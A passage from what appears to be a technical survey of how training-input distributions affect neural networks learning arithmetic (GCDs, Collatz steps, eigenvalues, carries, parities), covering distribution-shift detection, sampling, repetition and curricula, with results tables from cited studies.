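The gap is the covariance between the density ratio w and the loss. A detector responds to variation in w, but a shift raises the error only if the loss tends to be larger where w is larger. With the sparse method, for example, 20 lists are enough to detect the shift, yet at N = 16 the network's answers are within tolerance for 99.8 per cent of uniform lists.

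*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) also found, with pretrained models for tabular data, that inputs can change detectably without a harmful loss of accuracy. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, all five standalone detectors separated the old inputs from the new ones, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the same datasets fell by less than the study's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points.

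Tests can also miss harmful shifts. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated Rabanser and colleagues' measurements with 1,000 samples per test. On small colour photographs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests never detected images with tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier, and MMD detected them 7 per cent of the time. The alterations barely change the distribution of any single pixel.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking for harm by obtaining correct answers for the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the test sample, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. For sparse training, these inputs would be the lists without zeros. Another method, Detectron, needs no new answers. As *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes it, Detectron trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the test inputs. If the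 second model disagrees much more often than it would on inputs from the original distribution, the training data leave the test answers undetermined, so the method flags the shift as harmful.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give algorithms that take labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either reject or output a predictor. With high probability, any predictor they output must have a test error of at most ε. The algorithms must also output a predictor with high probability when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, which prevents them from always rejecting.

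One algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input entries. It rejects the test data if their moments differ from the training moments, and otherwise fits a low-degree polynomial to the training data. The squared difference between two low-degree polynomials is also a polynomial of fairly low degree, so its average is nearly the same under both distributions when the moments match. The method works for small decision trees on uniform ±1 inputs, but it is of little use for a parity of many entries, because on uniform inputs such a parity is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree.

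Another algorithm first narrows down the rules that could have produced the training data, then accepts only if few test inputs fall where the remaining rules disagree. Once uniform examples have identified a noise-free parity, no disagreement remains and the predictor is safe to use on every test distribution. Gradient training, however, produces only one network, without a list of the other rules that could have produced the data.

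A rejection does not prove that the shift causes errors, because the definition allows an algorithm to reject harmless shifts. For example, a moment test would reject uniform lists after sparse training even if the network answered them perfectly. Certifying a predictor can also take much longer than finding one. For monotone rules on d binary entries, where raising an entry never lowers the answer, known algorithms learn in roughly 2^√d time when the training and test distributions match. Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm with their guarantee needs time exponential in d for these rules.

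### Changing the distribution and holding the rest fixed

The most direct way to test whether a training distribution causes errors is to change it and retrain with the same architecture, number of examples, number of updates and test set. The optimiser's settings need tuning for each distribution, because settings that work well for one can work badly for another. Kikuchi and colleagues instead varied the architecture, using sixteen configurations, but this cannot by itself show that the shift makes training fragile.

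Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, changed the distribution in a task based on the Collatz sequence, which replaces an even number n with n/2 and an odd number with (3n + 1)/2. Their networks receive an odd number and predict the result of a "long step". This applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17 and 26, and then 13, so the answer is 13. If the odd rule applies k times and the halving k′ times, the answer is

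$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k\,(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}$$

In the example, k = 3 and k′ = 1. Charton and Narayanan trained a transformer for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12. Accuracy ranged from 99.7 per cent in bases 24 and 32 to 25 per cent in base 3.

When inputs are grouped by their remainder after division by a large enough power of two, the networks get either more than 95 per cent or less than 1 per cent of each group right. The base-11 network, whose overall accuracy was 37 per cent, scored 99.9, 99.9 and 96.6 per cent on inputs with remainders of 1, 9 and 11 after division by 16, and below 1 per cent on all others. Each group corresponds to particular loop lengths, k and k′. A given pair occurs with probability 1/2^(k+k′), and the networks learn the pairs roughly in order of k + k′, starting with the most common.

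Long loops are rare, so a shortage of training examples might explain the failures. Charton and Narayanan tested this by drawing k from 1 to 16, either uniformly or with probability proportional to 1/k, and then choosing a random number with that k. They kept the distribution of k′, the architecture and the test distribution the same, and used 600 million training examples. The table gives test accuracies for some bases.

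| Base | Natural inputs | Uniform k | Probability of k proportional to 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 97.6% |
| 54 | 90.3% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 49.3% | 87.2% |
| 33 | 89.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 27 | 71.8% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 25.2% | 0% | 0% |

Rebalancing reduced accuracy to between 0 and 1.3 per cent in all 28 odd bases. In even bases, uniform k mostly lowered accuracy, while the 1/k rule raised it in 12 bases and lowered it in 16. The largest gain, in base 54, is hard to interpret because a network trained on natural inputs in the main experiment had already scored above 95 per cent in that base. Variation between runs may therefore explain differences of a few points, but not the much larger drop in odd bases.

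The published results give only test accuracy, but we can use it to estimate how the odd-base networks did on their own training distribution. Half of all test inputs have k = 1, a quarter have k = 2, and so on. If a network's test accuracy rounds to zero, it must fail on nearly all the shorter loops, and it can have mastered at most those with k of about 12 or more. These loops make up less than a third of the training inputs with uniform k, and about a tenth under the 1/k rule. The networks must therefore have failed on at least two thirds of fresh inputs from the rebalanced distributions, so the problem was already present before the switch to the test distribution.

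The rarity of large k therefore does not explain the odd-base networks' errors. Charton and Narayanan suggest that these networks need the natural distribution to learn one group after another. A shortage of easy inputs could explain the failure with uniform k, where only 3 per cent of inputs have k = k′ = 1, compared with 25 per cent naturally. Under the 1/k rule, however, 15 per cent of inputs still belong to this easiest group. The experiment also replaced the natural inputs entirely, so it does not show whether adding a few extra long loops would help.

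The wrong answers suggest a different cause. In most odd bases, about 70 per cent of them are exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. The network does the arithmetic correctly but stops halving too soon, at the largest k′ it has learned for that k. For example, the base-27 network learned k′ only up to 3 for inputs with k = 1, so it would turn 21 into 32 and halve three times to get 4. The right answer is 1, which takes five halvings.

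When k itself is too large, the network usually calculates as if k were the largest value it has learned and k′ were 1. In more than 90 per cent of all failures, the network calculates correctly but with the wrong loop length. The training and test distributions were identical in the original experiment, so errors that fall mainly on rare inputs do not prove a mismatch.

### Number frequency in language models

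The equivalent experiment for a large language model would be to retrain it on text with altered number frequencies. The available evidence is mostly correlational. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate training text. It cites earlier evidence that arithmetic accuracy correlates much more strongly with operand frequency than with model size.

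Frequent numbers also tend to be short and small, which may itself make the arithmetic easier. Accuracy also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens, as *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tests whether accuracy is lower on word problems with larger numbers, assuming that large numbers are rarer in training. Its measure deliberately combines rarity with the number of digits, so it cannot separate their effects.

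### Looking for the rule inside the network

A network's internal features can provide evidence that no test score gives. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined networks that add two numbers modulo q. Individual units responded to the inputs in regular waves, and the network combined waves of several frequencies f. In their simplified model, the score for a candidate answer c to a + b is

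$$h(c) = \sum_f \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(c-a-b)}{q}\right)$$

Every wave peaks at the right answer, but one wave alone would barely distinguish it from its neighbours. With q = 257 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9997. Waves of different frequencies rarely peak together anywhere else, and McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log q is enough for a clear margin. There is no reason to expect such waves in a lookup table, so finding them suggests the network has learned something about the structure of modular addition.

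Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure this structure with a Fourier fraction, the share of variation that remains after averaging each hidden unit's response over all pairs with the same sum. The fraction is 1 if the units respond only to the sum, but it is a poor stand-in for accuracy. In 20 runs with p = 31, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent while the fraction rose only from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even an ideal solution for one type of network has a fraction of only 0.4, because its units also respond to other combinations of the two numbers, such as their difference.

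They therefore also check more directly, by keeping the hidden features fixed and fitting a new output layer to the training pairs. In the same 20 runs, the refitted layer reached 90 per cent on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the features already supported the rule while the network was still giving wrong answers.

Periodic features can also represent numbers without representing how to add them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found wave patterns in the vectors that language models use for numbers, and could recover the numbers from these vectors almost perfectly. The precision of the vectors explained a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and aligning them more closely with the wave pattern reduced the errors. This intervention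 is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but it concerns the inputs to the calculation rather than the calculation itself.

The same caution applies to the sparse method, where the angular embedding places the numbers on a circle before training. The studies of hidden units by McCracken and by Kumar also use sums of two numbers, for which researchers can examine every input. With 16 numbers they can only sample the inputs, and a network that has learned to add five numbers may have clear periodic features and still fail on full lists. To diagnose a mismatch, researchers would need to measure the features on the inputs that fail. They could fit a new output layer on sparse lists and test it on uniform ones. High accuracy would mean the fault was in the original output layer. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the new layer also learned from sparse lists.

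## Choosing which numbers to train on in other arithmetic tasks

Sparse lists help because short sums are easier than long ones. Many arithmetic tasks take only one or two numbers, or a matrix, so there is no list to fill with zeros. For these tasks, researchers have instead changed how large the numbers are, which answers they produce and how often each example appears.

### Greatest common divisors

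The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the GCD of pairs of numbers up to M = 1,000,000, written as digits in a chosen base.

Under uniform sampling, 90 per cent of the numbers are above 100,000, and the training data almost never includes a pair as simple as 6 and 9. Charton instead uses log-uniform sampling, which draws x uniformly between 0 and ln M and rounds e^x to the nearest whole number. The probability of drawing a number a is then about 1/(a ln M), so one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are below 10 in 3 per cent of pairs and below 100 in 11 per cent.

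The test pairs stayed uniform. Across all the bases, accuracy ranged from 61 to 97 per cent after uniform training and from 94 to 99 per cent after log-uniform training. For example:

| Base | Accuracy, uniform training | Accuracy, log-uniform training | GCDs learned, uniform | GCDs learned, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 97.6% | 13 | 48 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 97.2% | 2 | 44 |
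| 420 | 96.8% | 98.1% | 38 | 59 |
| 1000 | 84.7% | 99.1% | 14 | 71 |

The last two columns show how many GCDs from 1 to 100 the network gets right on another test set, which has about 1,000 pairs for each GCD. (In base 1000, longer uniform training raised the count from 14 to 22.) This count is useful because accuracy on uniform pairs makes the network look better than it is. The probability that two uniform numbers have GCD k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61 per cent for k = 1, so the base-31 network did hardly better on uniform pairs than one that always answers 1.

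The mismatch is larger here than for sparse lists. If we ignore rounding, the density ratio of a pair (a, b) is

$$w(a,b) \approx \frac{ab}{M^2}\,(\ln M)^2$$

which reaches about 191 when both numbers are close to a million. The sparse method's largest ratio is 6.7 for lists of 16 numbers. Both numbers exceed 100,000 in 81 per cent of test pairs but in only 2.8 per cent of training pairs. Charton's runs processed 300 million examples, though, so they still included about 8 million pairs of this kind.

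### A sieve instead of Euclid's algorithm

The usual way to find a GCD is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller one. For 160 and 120, this gives 120 and 40, then 40 and 0, so the answer is 40.

Charton found that each network acts as if it had a list of divisors it can detect, and answers with the largest one that divides both numbers. After uniform training, the list usually contains only products of the base's prime factors, because the last few digits are enough to test for these. In base 2, the network in effect counts the zeros at the end. The numbers 8 and 12 (1000 and 1100 in binary) share two final zeros, so the network correctly answers 4. The numbers 7 and 14 (111 and 1110) share none, so it answers 1 instead of 7.

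This account predicts the base-2 accuracy. The network should be right whenever the GCD is a power of two, which has probability

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\cdots\right) = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 81.1\%$$

and the measured accuracy was 81.6 per cent. Networks with anything from 300,000 to 700 million parameters gave nearly the same results.

With log-uniform training, the network learns further primes, roughly in increasing order. Each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs by whether their GCD is a multiple of it, as a sieve does. In base 10 the network learned the primes up to 11. The best network, in base 2401, still got 27 of the first 100 GCDs wrong. It answered 1 when the GCD was any of the 16 primes from 29 upwards, and it also failed on some of their multiples and on 49, 81 and 98. Its accuracy on uniform pairs was still 99.1 per cent, because these GCDs are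 rare. Two kinds of recurrent network also improved, from 15 learned GCDs in base 10 to between 30 and 45, so the effect isn't specific to transformers.

Charton suggests that log-uniform sampling lets the network memorise easy cases and build on them. The earlier calculations for modular addition suggest a more specific reason why it helps. Every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3, so a number's remainder modulo 3 equals the sum of its digits modulo 3. Testing a six-digit number for divisibility by 3 therefore means adding six nearly uniform entries modulo 3, and this kind of rule is hard to learn from uniform inputs. For a one-digit number, the sum has only one entry. For most other primes the digits have different weights, but the argument is the same.

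If this is right, log-uniform numbers help for the same reason as sparse lists, because their missing leading digits act as zeros. It would also explain why models trained on uniform inputs learned primes outside the base's factors only in bases of 625 or more, where numbers below a million have two or three digits. This is still a conjecture, because the experiments did not vary the number of digits separately from the base.

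### Balancing the answers

Log-uniform operands hardly change how often each GCD occurs, and under uniform sampling a GCD of 50 appears about once in 4,100 pairs. Charton therefore tried choosing the GCD k first, from 1 to 100 with probability proportional to 1/k, and then multiplying two numbers with no common factor by k. Combined with log-uniform operands, this raised the number of GCDs learned in bases of 1000 and above from 56–73 to 87–91.

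The improvement changes abruptly with the exponent. In base 1000, the network learned 71 GCDs when probabilities fell as 1/k² or 1/k^1.5, and 91 when they fell as 1/k or 1/√k.

Accuracy on uniform pairs fell in every base. In base 10 it fell from 97.6 to 94.3 per cent, even though the number of learned GCDs rose from 48 to 65. Under the 1/k rule, pairs with GCD 1 make up only 19 per cent of the training data, compared with 61 per cent of the test data. The rule also never produces a GCD above 100, so the density ratio is infinite for the roughly 0.6 per cent of test pairs with such GCDs. In base 2 the network failed to learn GCD 1, and its accuracy was 16.5 per cent.

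When a network was trained in base 10 on uniform operands, with all 100 GCDs equally common, its accuracy on uniform pairs was 81, 6 and 4 per cent at three successive checks, but the number of GCDs it got right stayed at about 14. The network had learned to recognise factors of 2 and 5, and gave a single answer to most pairs whose GCD was divisible by neither. That answer was 1 at the first check, 11 or 19 at the second, and 73 at the third.

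Under natural proportions, 84 per cent of the pairs in this group have GCD 1, so 1 is the best single answer. When all GCDs are equally common, the group contains 40 different GCDs and no answer is better than another. The imbalance in the natural data had led the network to the correct answer for GCD 1.

With long training in large bases, networks nevertheless learned the most GCDs when the GCDs in their training data were uniformly distributed. A base-1000 network learned 95 of the first 100, and networks in larger bases learned up to 99. The base-1000 network was least accurate on the GCDs that are most common among random pairs, with 43 per cent of pairs right for GCD 1, 74 per cent for GCD 2 and 85 per cent for GCD 3. Its accuracy on uniformly drawn pairs could therefore be at most about 60 per cent. Whether balancing the answers helps depends on whether the test set is uniform over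 pairs or over GCDs.

Adding a small share of pairs with uniformly chosen GCDs to the training data can speed up learning without these problems. In base 30, with a 5 per cent share, the network learned 25 GCDs after 9 million examples instead of 75 million. The same share did not help in large bases.

### Which matrices to train on

Researchers also have to choose a training distribution for matrices. The obvious way to generate a symmetric matrix is to draw each entry independently and uniformly, subject to the symmetry. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. For large matrices generated this way, the distribution of eigenvalues follows a semicircular curve centred on zero.

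In *Linear algebra with transformers*, Charton (2021) also built matrices with other eigenvalue distributions, by replacing the eigenvalues of random symmetric matrices and keeping their eigenvectors. The Laplace distribution, for example, produces many values near zero and a few very large ones. The table shows the percentage of test matrices for which a transformer predicted the eigenvalues to within 2 per cent.

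| Training matrices | Independent entries | Positive eigenvalues | Uniform eigenvalues | Gaussian eigenvalues | Laplace eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entries | 100 | 0 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Independent entries of varying scale | 98 | 0 | 60 | 59 | 53 |
| Independent entries and positive eigenvalues | 99 | 99 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Laplace eigenvalues | 99 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

Adding matrices with positive eigenvalues to the default training set helped on test matrices with positive eigenvalues but not on the others. Training only on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues worked on almost every kind of test matrix, including the default ones.

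Training on matrices with Laplace or Gaussian eigenvalues also took fewer examples. In *What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022), networks needed 3.6 million 5 × 5 matrices from the default distribution to reach 99 per cent accuracy on that distribution, but only 2.7 million with Laplace eigenvalues and 2.4 million with Gaussian ones. For 8 × 8 matrices, training took 11.4 million examples with Gaussian eigenvalues and 13.2 million with Laplace ones, while the best network trained on the default distribution was at 0.5 per cent accuracy after 36 million.

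The apparent gain is even larger for 10 × 10 matrices, but part of it comes from using deeper networks. The best standard network in the 2021 study reached 25 per cent after 360 million default matrices, while deeper networks trained on Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues needed 13 to 23 million examples to succeed. Other deep networks in the 2021 study had already reached 99 per cent with 32 to 85 million default matrices.

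Networks trained only on matrices with positive eigenvalues transfer badly to distributions with both signs, scoring between 0 and 5 per cent. This is close to the share of 5 × 5 test matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive, which is 1/2^5, or about 3 per cent, if the signs are independent.

Transfer in the other direction, from Laplace to positive eigenvalues, works even when positive matrices are rare in training. If the test eigenvalues are the absolute values of Laplace draws, each positive n × n matrix is 2^n times as likely in the test as in Laplace training, or 32, 256 and 1,024 times as likely for n = 5, 8 and 10. Charton reports 100 per cent accuracy at all three sizes.

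The default distribution may fail on positive matrices because they are even rarer. A 5 × 5 matrix with only positive eigenvalues must have five positive diagonal entries, which has a probability of 1/32. Each of its ten independent off-diagonal entries must also be smaller in absolute value than the geometric mean of the two corresponding diagonal entries.

Charton used matrix inversion to test whether wide distributions succeed because they contain more of the difficult cases, which for inversion are matrices whose largest eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than their smallest. Uniform eigenvalues produce the fewest such matrices, yet training on uniform eigenvalues transferred about as well as training on Gaussian or Laplace ones, so the explanation fails. A mismatch between training and test distributions also clearly reduced accuracy on inversion. Networks trained on default matrices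 got 81 per cent of default test matrices right, compared with 62 to 67 per cent for networks trained on the other distributions.

### Carries in ordinary addition

When we add two numbers column by column, a column produces a carry by itself if its two digits sum to 10 or more. For uniform digits this has a probability of 0.45. If the digits sum to exactly 9, the column produces a carry only when it receives one. Ten of the 100 digit pairs sum to 9, so this has a probability of 1/10. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least the next k columns in this way is therefore

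$$0.45 \times \left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^k$$

When two 20-digit numbers are added, a carry can start in any of 15 columns and still pass through five more. Only about one in 15,000 additions of uniformly sampled numbers contains such a chain.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested two corrections to uniform sampling for sums of numbers with up to three digits. The first balanced the number of digits. Its 10,000 training examples included all 100 sums of one-digit numbers, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, whereas uniform sampling would give about 1, 99 and 9,900. The second balanced the number of carries, with about 2,500 examples each of sums with zero, one, two and three carries.

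Both corrections improved accuracy in every case. Random sampling did relatively poorly even on two-digit sums, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a shortage of examples. They balanced digits and carries by default in their later addition experiments.

Neither correction changes the three-digit sums much. Balancing the digits lowers their share from 99 to 90 per cent, so their density ratio is only 1.1. Under uniform sampling, 17 per cent of sums have no carries, 36 per cent have one, 34 per cent have two and 14 per cent have three, so giving each group an equal share of 25 per cent is also a mild adjustment.

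Balancing the number of carries also leaves long carry chains rare. Most sums with three carries contain at least one later column that would produce a carry by itself. A carry from the units passes through two columns that each sum to 9 in only 3.3 per cent of them. Balancing raises the expected number of such sums in a training set of 10,000 from 45 to 83. To make long chains common, a sampler would have to choose the chain length first, as the sparse method does with the number of filled entries.

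Comparing two numbers raises a similar problem. Only about one in a thousand pairs of equal-length numbers drawn uniformly has the same first three digits, so the later digits seldom decide which number is larger. In experiments on comparison and sorting, *Shattered Compositionality* found that transformers that learn several subskills at once can mix them up when the input distribution changes.

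### Numbers longer than any in training

Uniform sampling makes long carry chains rare, but a limit on the length of the training numbers excludes longer numbers entirely, so the ratio of their test density to their training density is infinite. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones.

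For addition, changing the architecture was enough for networks to generalise well beyond five digits. Networks that represented each digit's absolute position failed on ten-digit sums. The best networks that represented the distances between digits scored 97 to 98 per cent on 15-digit sums, but only about 20 per cent on 20-digit sums.

Long carry chains do not seem to explain the remaining errors. In a network with 57 per cent accuracy on 20-digit sums, nearly all the errors occurred on sums with carries in at least two consecutive columns. This is weak evidence that carries cause errors because, by direct calculation, about 98.5 per cent of uniform 20-digit sums have such carries. Jelassi and colleagues also found that longer runs of carries made no further difference.

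With either way of representing positions, the network had zero accuracy when multiplying six-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. Jelassi and colleagues then made 50 of the 5,000 first operands in the training set 35 digits long, and the network reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both five-digit and 35-digit multiplication. If the test consists of random 35-digit numbers, giving them 1 per cent of the training distribution lowers the density ratio from infinity to 100.

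With fewer than 25 long examples, the network did not learn 35-digit multiplication. The number it needed grew slowly with the size of the training set:

| First operands in training | Long examples needed | Their share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 0.7% | 143 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A density ratio of 1,000 was therefore acceptable for the largest set, but the smallest needed a ratio of about 33. The number of distinct long examples seems to matter more than their share.

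The network learned only the lengths it was trained on, and still failed on odd lengths after training with extra examples of even ones. With 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35, it scored above 95 per cent at every length. That is an average of 17 per length, fewer than the 25 it needed for 35 digits alone, so training on several lengths together probably makes each somewhat easier to learn.

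A gap in the training data doesn't always cause a failure. Lee and colleagues left 500 numbers out of the training sums, and a network that wrote the answer's last digit first still added those numbers almost perfectly. When they left out every number with a 5 in the units place, the same kind of network got only 66 per cent of sums with such numbers right. The first network had seen the digits of the 500 missing numbers in the same positions in other numbers, but the second had no examples from which to learn how to add a 5 in the units column.

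### Showing some examples more often

Log-uniform sampling makes small numbers common, but it also repeats the same pairs many times. In a run of 300 million examples, about 8 million have two one-digit numbers. There are only 81 such pairs, so each appears roughly 100,000 times on average. The benefit could come from the numbers being small or from the repetition.

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, studied repetition without favouring small numbers. They drew pairs uniformly up to a million and showed a random subset more often than the rest. For GCDs in base 1000, they limited the data to 100 million distinct pairs and trained on 600 million examples. The network learned 37 GCDs when all pairs appeared equally often. When 50,000 random pairs appeared 3,000 times each, it learned 69, close to the 71 it learned from log-uniform operands in the same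 base.

The two studies used different batch sizes and training lengths, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, it shows that the low counts from the 2023 study are no longer good evidence that uniform operands are unsuitable for learning GCDs. Training on 25 million uniform pairs, each shown about 42 times, led to 62 learned GCDs even without a special subset.

The effect was stronger for multiplying two numbers modulo 67. Networks that saw 600 million examples once each always output 0 and scored 3 per cent. When 25 million random examples appeared 18 times each and another 150 million appeared once, accuracy was 92 per cent. Showing 2.5 million examples 60 times each and another 450 million once gave 68 per cent. A smoother distribution of repetitions gave 70 per cent.

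Charton and Kempe place this outside the usual study of distribution shift, because a random subset follows the same distribution as the whole. But once the subset is fixed, each of its members is many times more likely to appear in training than in the test. The randomised variant of positive distribution shift describes this well.

Deliberately choosing which examples to repeat did not help, which is hard to explain if networks benefit only from easier inputs. Mixing repeated and non-repeated examples in the same batches was essential.

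*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) offers a theory of how repetition speeds up learning. In its experiments on associative recall, performance rose as attention concentrated on the relevant positions, and repetition made both happen sooner. No one has yet shown that the theory accounts for the results on GCDs or modular multiplication.

### Power laws and density ratios

Several of these samplers follow power laws. Log-uniform sampling picks the number *a* with probability proportional to 1/*a*, and Charton's better rules for choosing the GCD use 1/*k* or 1/√*k*. But a power law doesn't help by itself. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in strings from an artificial grammar. It varied the frequencies of the lowest-level rules from uniform to a single rule taking all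 the probability. As the training set grew, the loss eventually fell at the same rate across these distributions. In the arithmetic tasks, the benefit must therefore depend on which inputs the power law makes common.

The size of the mismatch is also a poor guide. The density ratios in the table are calculated from the sampling rules. The last row is the Collatz experiment from the previous section, which made long loops more common.

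| Task and training inputs | Test inputs | Largest density ratio | Accuracy with the default training inputs | Accuracy with the changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 16 numbers modulo 257, sparse lists | Uniform lists | 6.7 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| GCD in base 10, log-uniform numbers | Uniform pairs | 191 | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| Multiplication, 1% with 35 digits | 35-digit numbers | 100 | about 0% | nearly 100% |
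| Collatz steps in base 27, loop length k with probability proportional to 1/k | Natural inputs | 1.7 | 71.8% | 1.3% |

(The Collatz ratio leaves out loops longer than 16, which make up about one test input in 65,000.)

The successful samplers all include some full-difficulty inputs throughout training. The Collatz sampler did too, and it had the smallest density ratio of the four, so including these inputs is not enough to make a sampler succeed.

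The studies differ on which other inputs to add. Sparse lists and log-uniform numbers add easy cases, while balanced carries and extra long numbers add cases that the original sampler made rare or impossible. Charton and Kempe's random subset adds neither. In the Collatz experiment, making some rare cases more common made results worse in every odd base. One possible reason is that learning a short sum helps with a longer one, while the Collatz networks learned each loop length largely separately. Extra examples of long loops would then replace common cases without making the other loops easier to learn.

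## Changing the mixture during training, and reweighting the loss

The samplers described so far keep the same proportions of easy and hard inputs throughout training. A curriculum changes these proportions, usually by starting with easy inputs and moving towards the test distribution. Importance weighting leaves the inputs unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its test density to its training density, so that the weighted training loss estimates the test risk.

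### Why biased parities do not carry over to uniform ones

Cornacchia and Mossel trained a two-layer network on the parity of 20 out of 100 entries, with each entry equal to +1 with probability 39/40. The network learned the parity on its training distribution but got half of uniformly random inputs wrong.

They attribute this to the number of +1 entries, which concentrates around different values in the two distributions. Biased inputs average 97.5 such entries, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and uniform inputs average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. For an input with exactly 50, the density ratio is finite but more than 10^50, so in practice no training set will contain one.

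Let t be the number of relevant entries that are −1, so that the answer is +1 when t is even. By direct calculation, t is at most 4 in 99.99 per cent of biased inputs and at least 5 in 99.4 per cent of uniform ones. Training on biased inputs therefore gives the network examples of the answer alternating over the first few values of t, but almost no examples with larger t.

Cornacchia and Mossel define "Hamming mixtures", which follow one parity when an input has few +1 entries and a different parity when it has many. A learner that sees only biased examples cannot distinguish a Hamming mixture from an ordinary parity.

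### What networks do on inputs they have not seen

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies which answers a network gives when part of the input space is missing from training. Every function of ±1 entries can be written as a weighted sum of products of entries, and the degree of a product is the number of entries in it. Among the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree solution puts as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on.

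Suppose the rule is x_1x_2 and no training input has x_1 = x_2 = −1. The function x_1 + x_2 − 1 is correct on the other three combinations but gives −3 instead of +1 on the missing one. It has a lower degree than the rule because it contains no product of two entries. A transformer trained on this task with 15-entry inputs learned almost exactly this function. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues prove the preference for low-degree functions in some simpler models, including one with random hidden units in which only the output layer is trained, but the evidence for transformers is experimental.

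Now suppose that training shows only inputs with at most r entries of −1. Exactly one function of degree r or lower fits a parity on all of them. For r = 2, it is

$$2t^2 - 4t + 1$$

This gives 1, −1 and 1 for t = 0, 1 and 2, as the parity does, but 7, 17 and 31 for t = 3, 4 and 5. The sign never changes again, so it matches the parity on only about half of the uniform inputs. The same is true for other values of r, because all r sign changes happen between t = 0 and t = r.

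This may explain the 50 per cent error in Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment, but it does not fit exactly. Their training inputs had no strict limit on the number of −1 entries, and fully connected networks like theirs follow the minimum-degree rule less closely than transformers do. The preference also disappeared in some transformers that had no positional embeddings and could attend only to earlier positions.

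### Moving the bias towards uniform

Biased inputs reveal which entries matter, so Cornacchia and Mossel propose training on them first and on uniform inputs afterwards. In their proofs, the first layer learns the relevant entries from one large biased batch, and the output layer then learns from uniform inputs how the answer depends on those entries. For a parity of 20 entries, the second step amounts to fitting a function of t, which takes only 21 values.

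Learning a parity of k out of d entries with a curriculum takes about d³k⁸ computations, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the loss function is an unusual one suited to the analysis. Without a curriculum, the number of computations that gradient methods of limited precision need grows as d to a power proportional to k.

In the experiment with 20 relevant entries, the network's error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout the biased stage and fell quickly to zero once the uniform stage began. The whole run took 16,000 epochs. When the input distribution instead shifted gradually from biased to uniform, the error declined slowly to zero. A network trained only on uniform inputs still performed no better than chance after 25,000 epochs.

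The initial bias can also be too strong. For a parity of 10 out of 100 entries, training took more than 100,000 steps when the probability of +1 was 0.999. At that probability, about 90 per cent of the inputs contain no −1, so few are informative.

The Degree-Curriculum of Abbe, Bengio and colleagues uses more stages. It trains on examples with at most r entries of −1 until the loss falls below a threshold, then raises r. A network biased towards low-degree functions should learn a function of degree r at each stage and add higher-degree products at the next, instead of learning the full parity at once. With r rising by one at a time, the network learned the parity of all 30 entries. Ordinary training of the same network failed even with 100,000 examples.

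Sorting an existing data set in this way may leave the early stages nearly empty. Of 100,000 inputs with 30 entries each, drawn uniformly at random, only about 16 have five or fewer −1s. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more efficient when the experimenter can generate examples for each stage.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) changes the network's intermediate steps as well as the training data. Each phase lets one more entry vary, keeps the later ones at +1, and gives the transformer an extra internal token. In the simplified analysis, this token stores the parity of the entries freed so far, so the next phase only has to combine that parity with one new entry. The method substantially outperformed a curriculum that changed only the data.

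### The same examples in a different order

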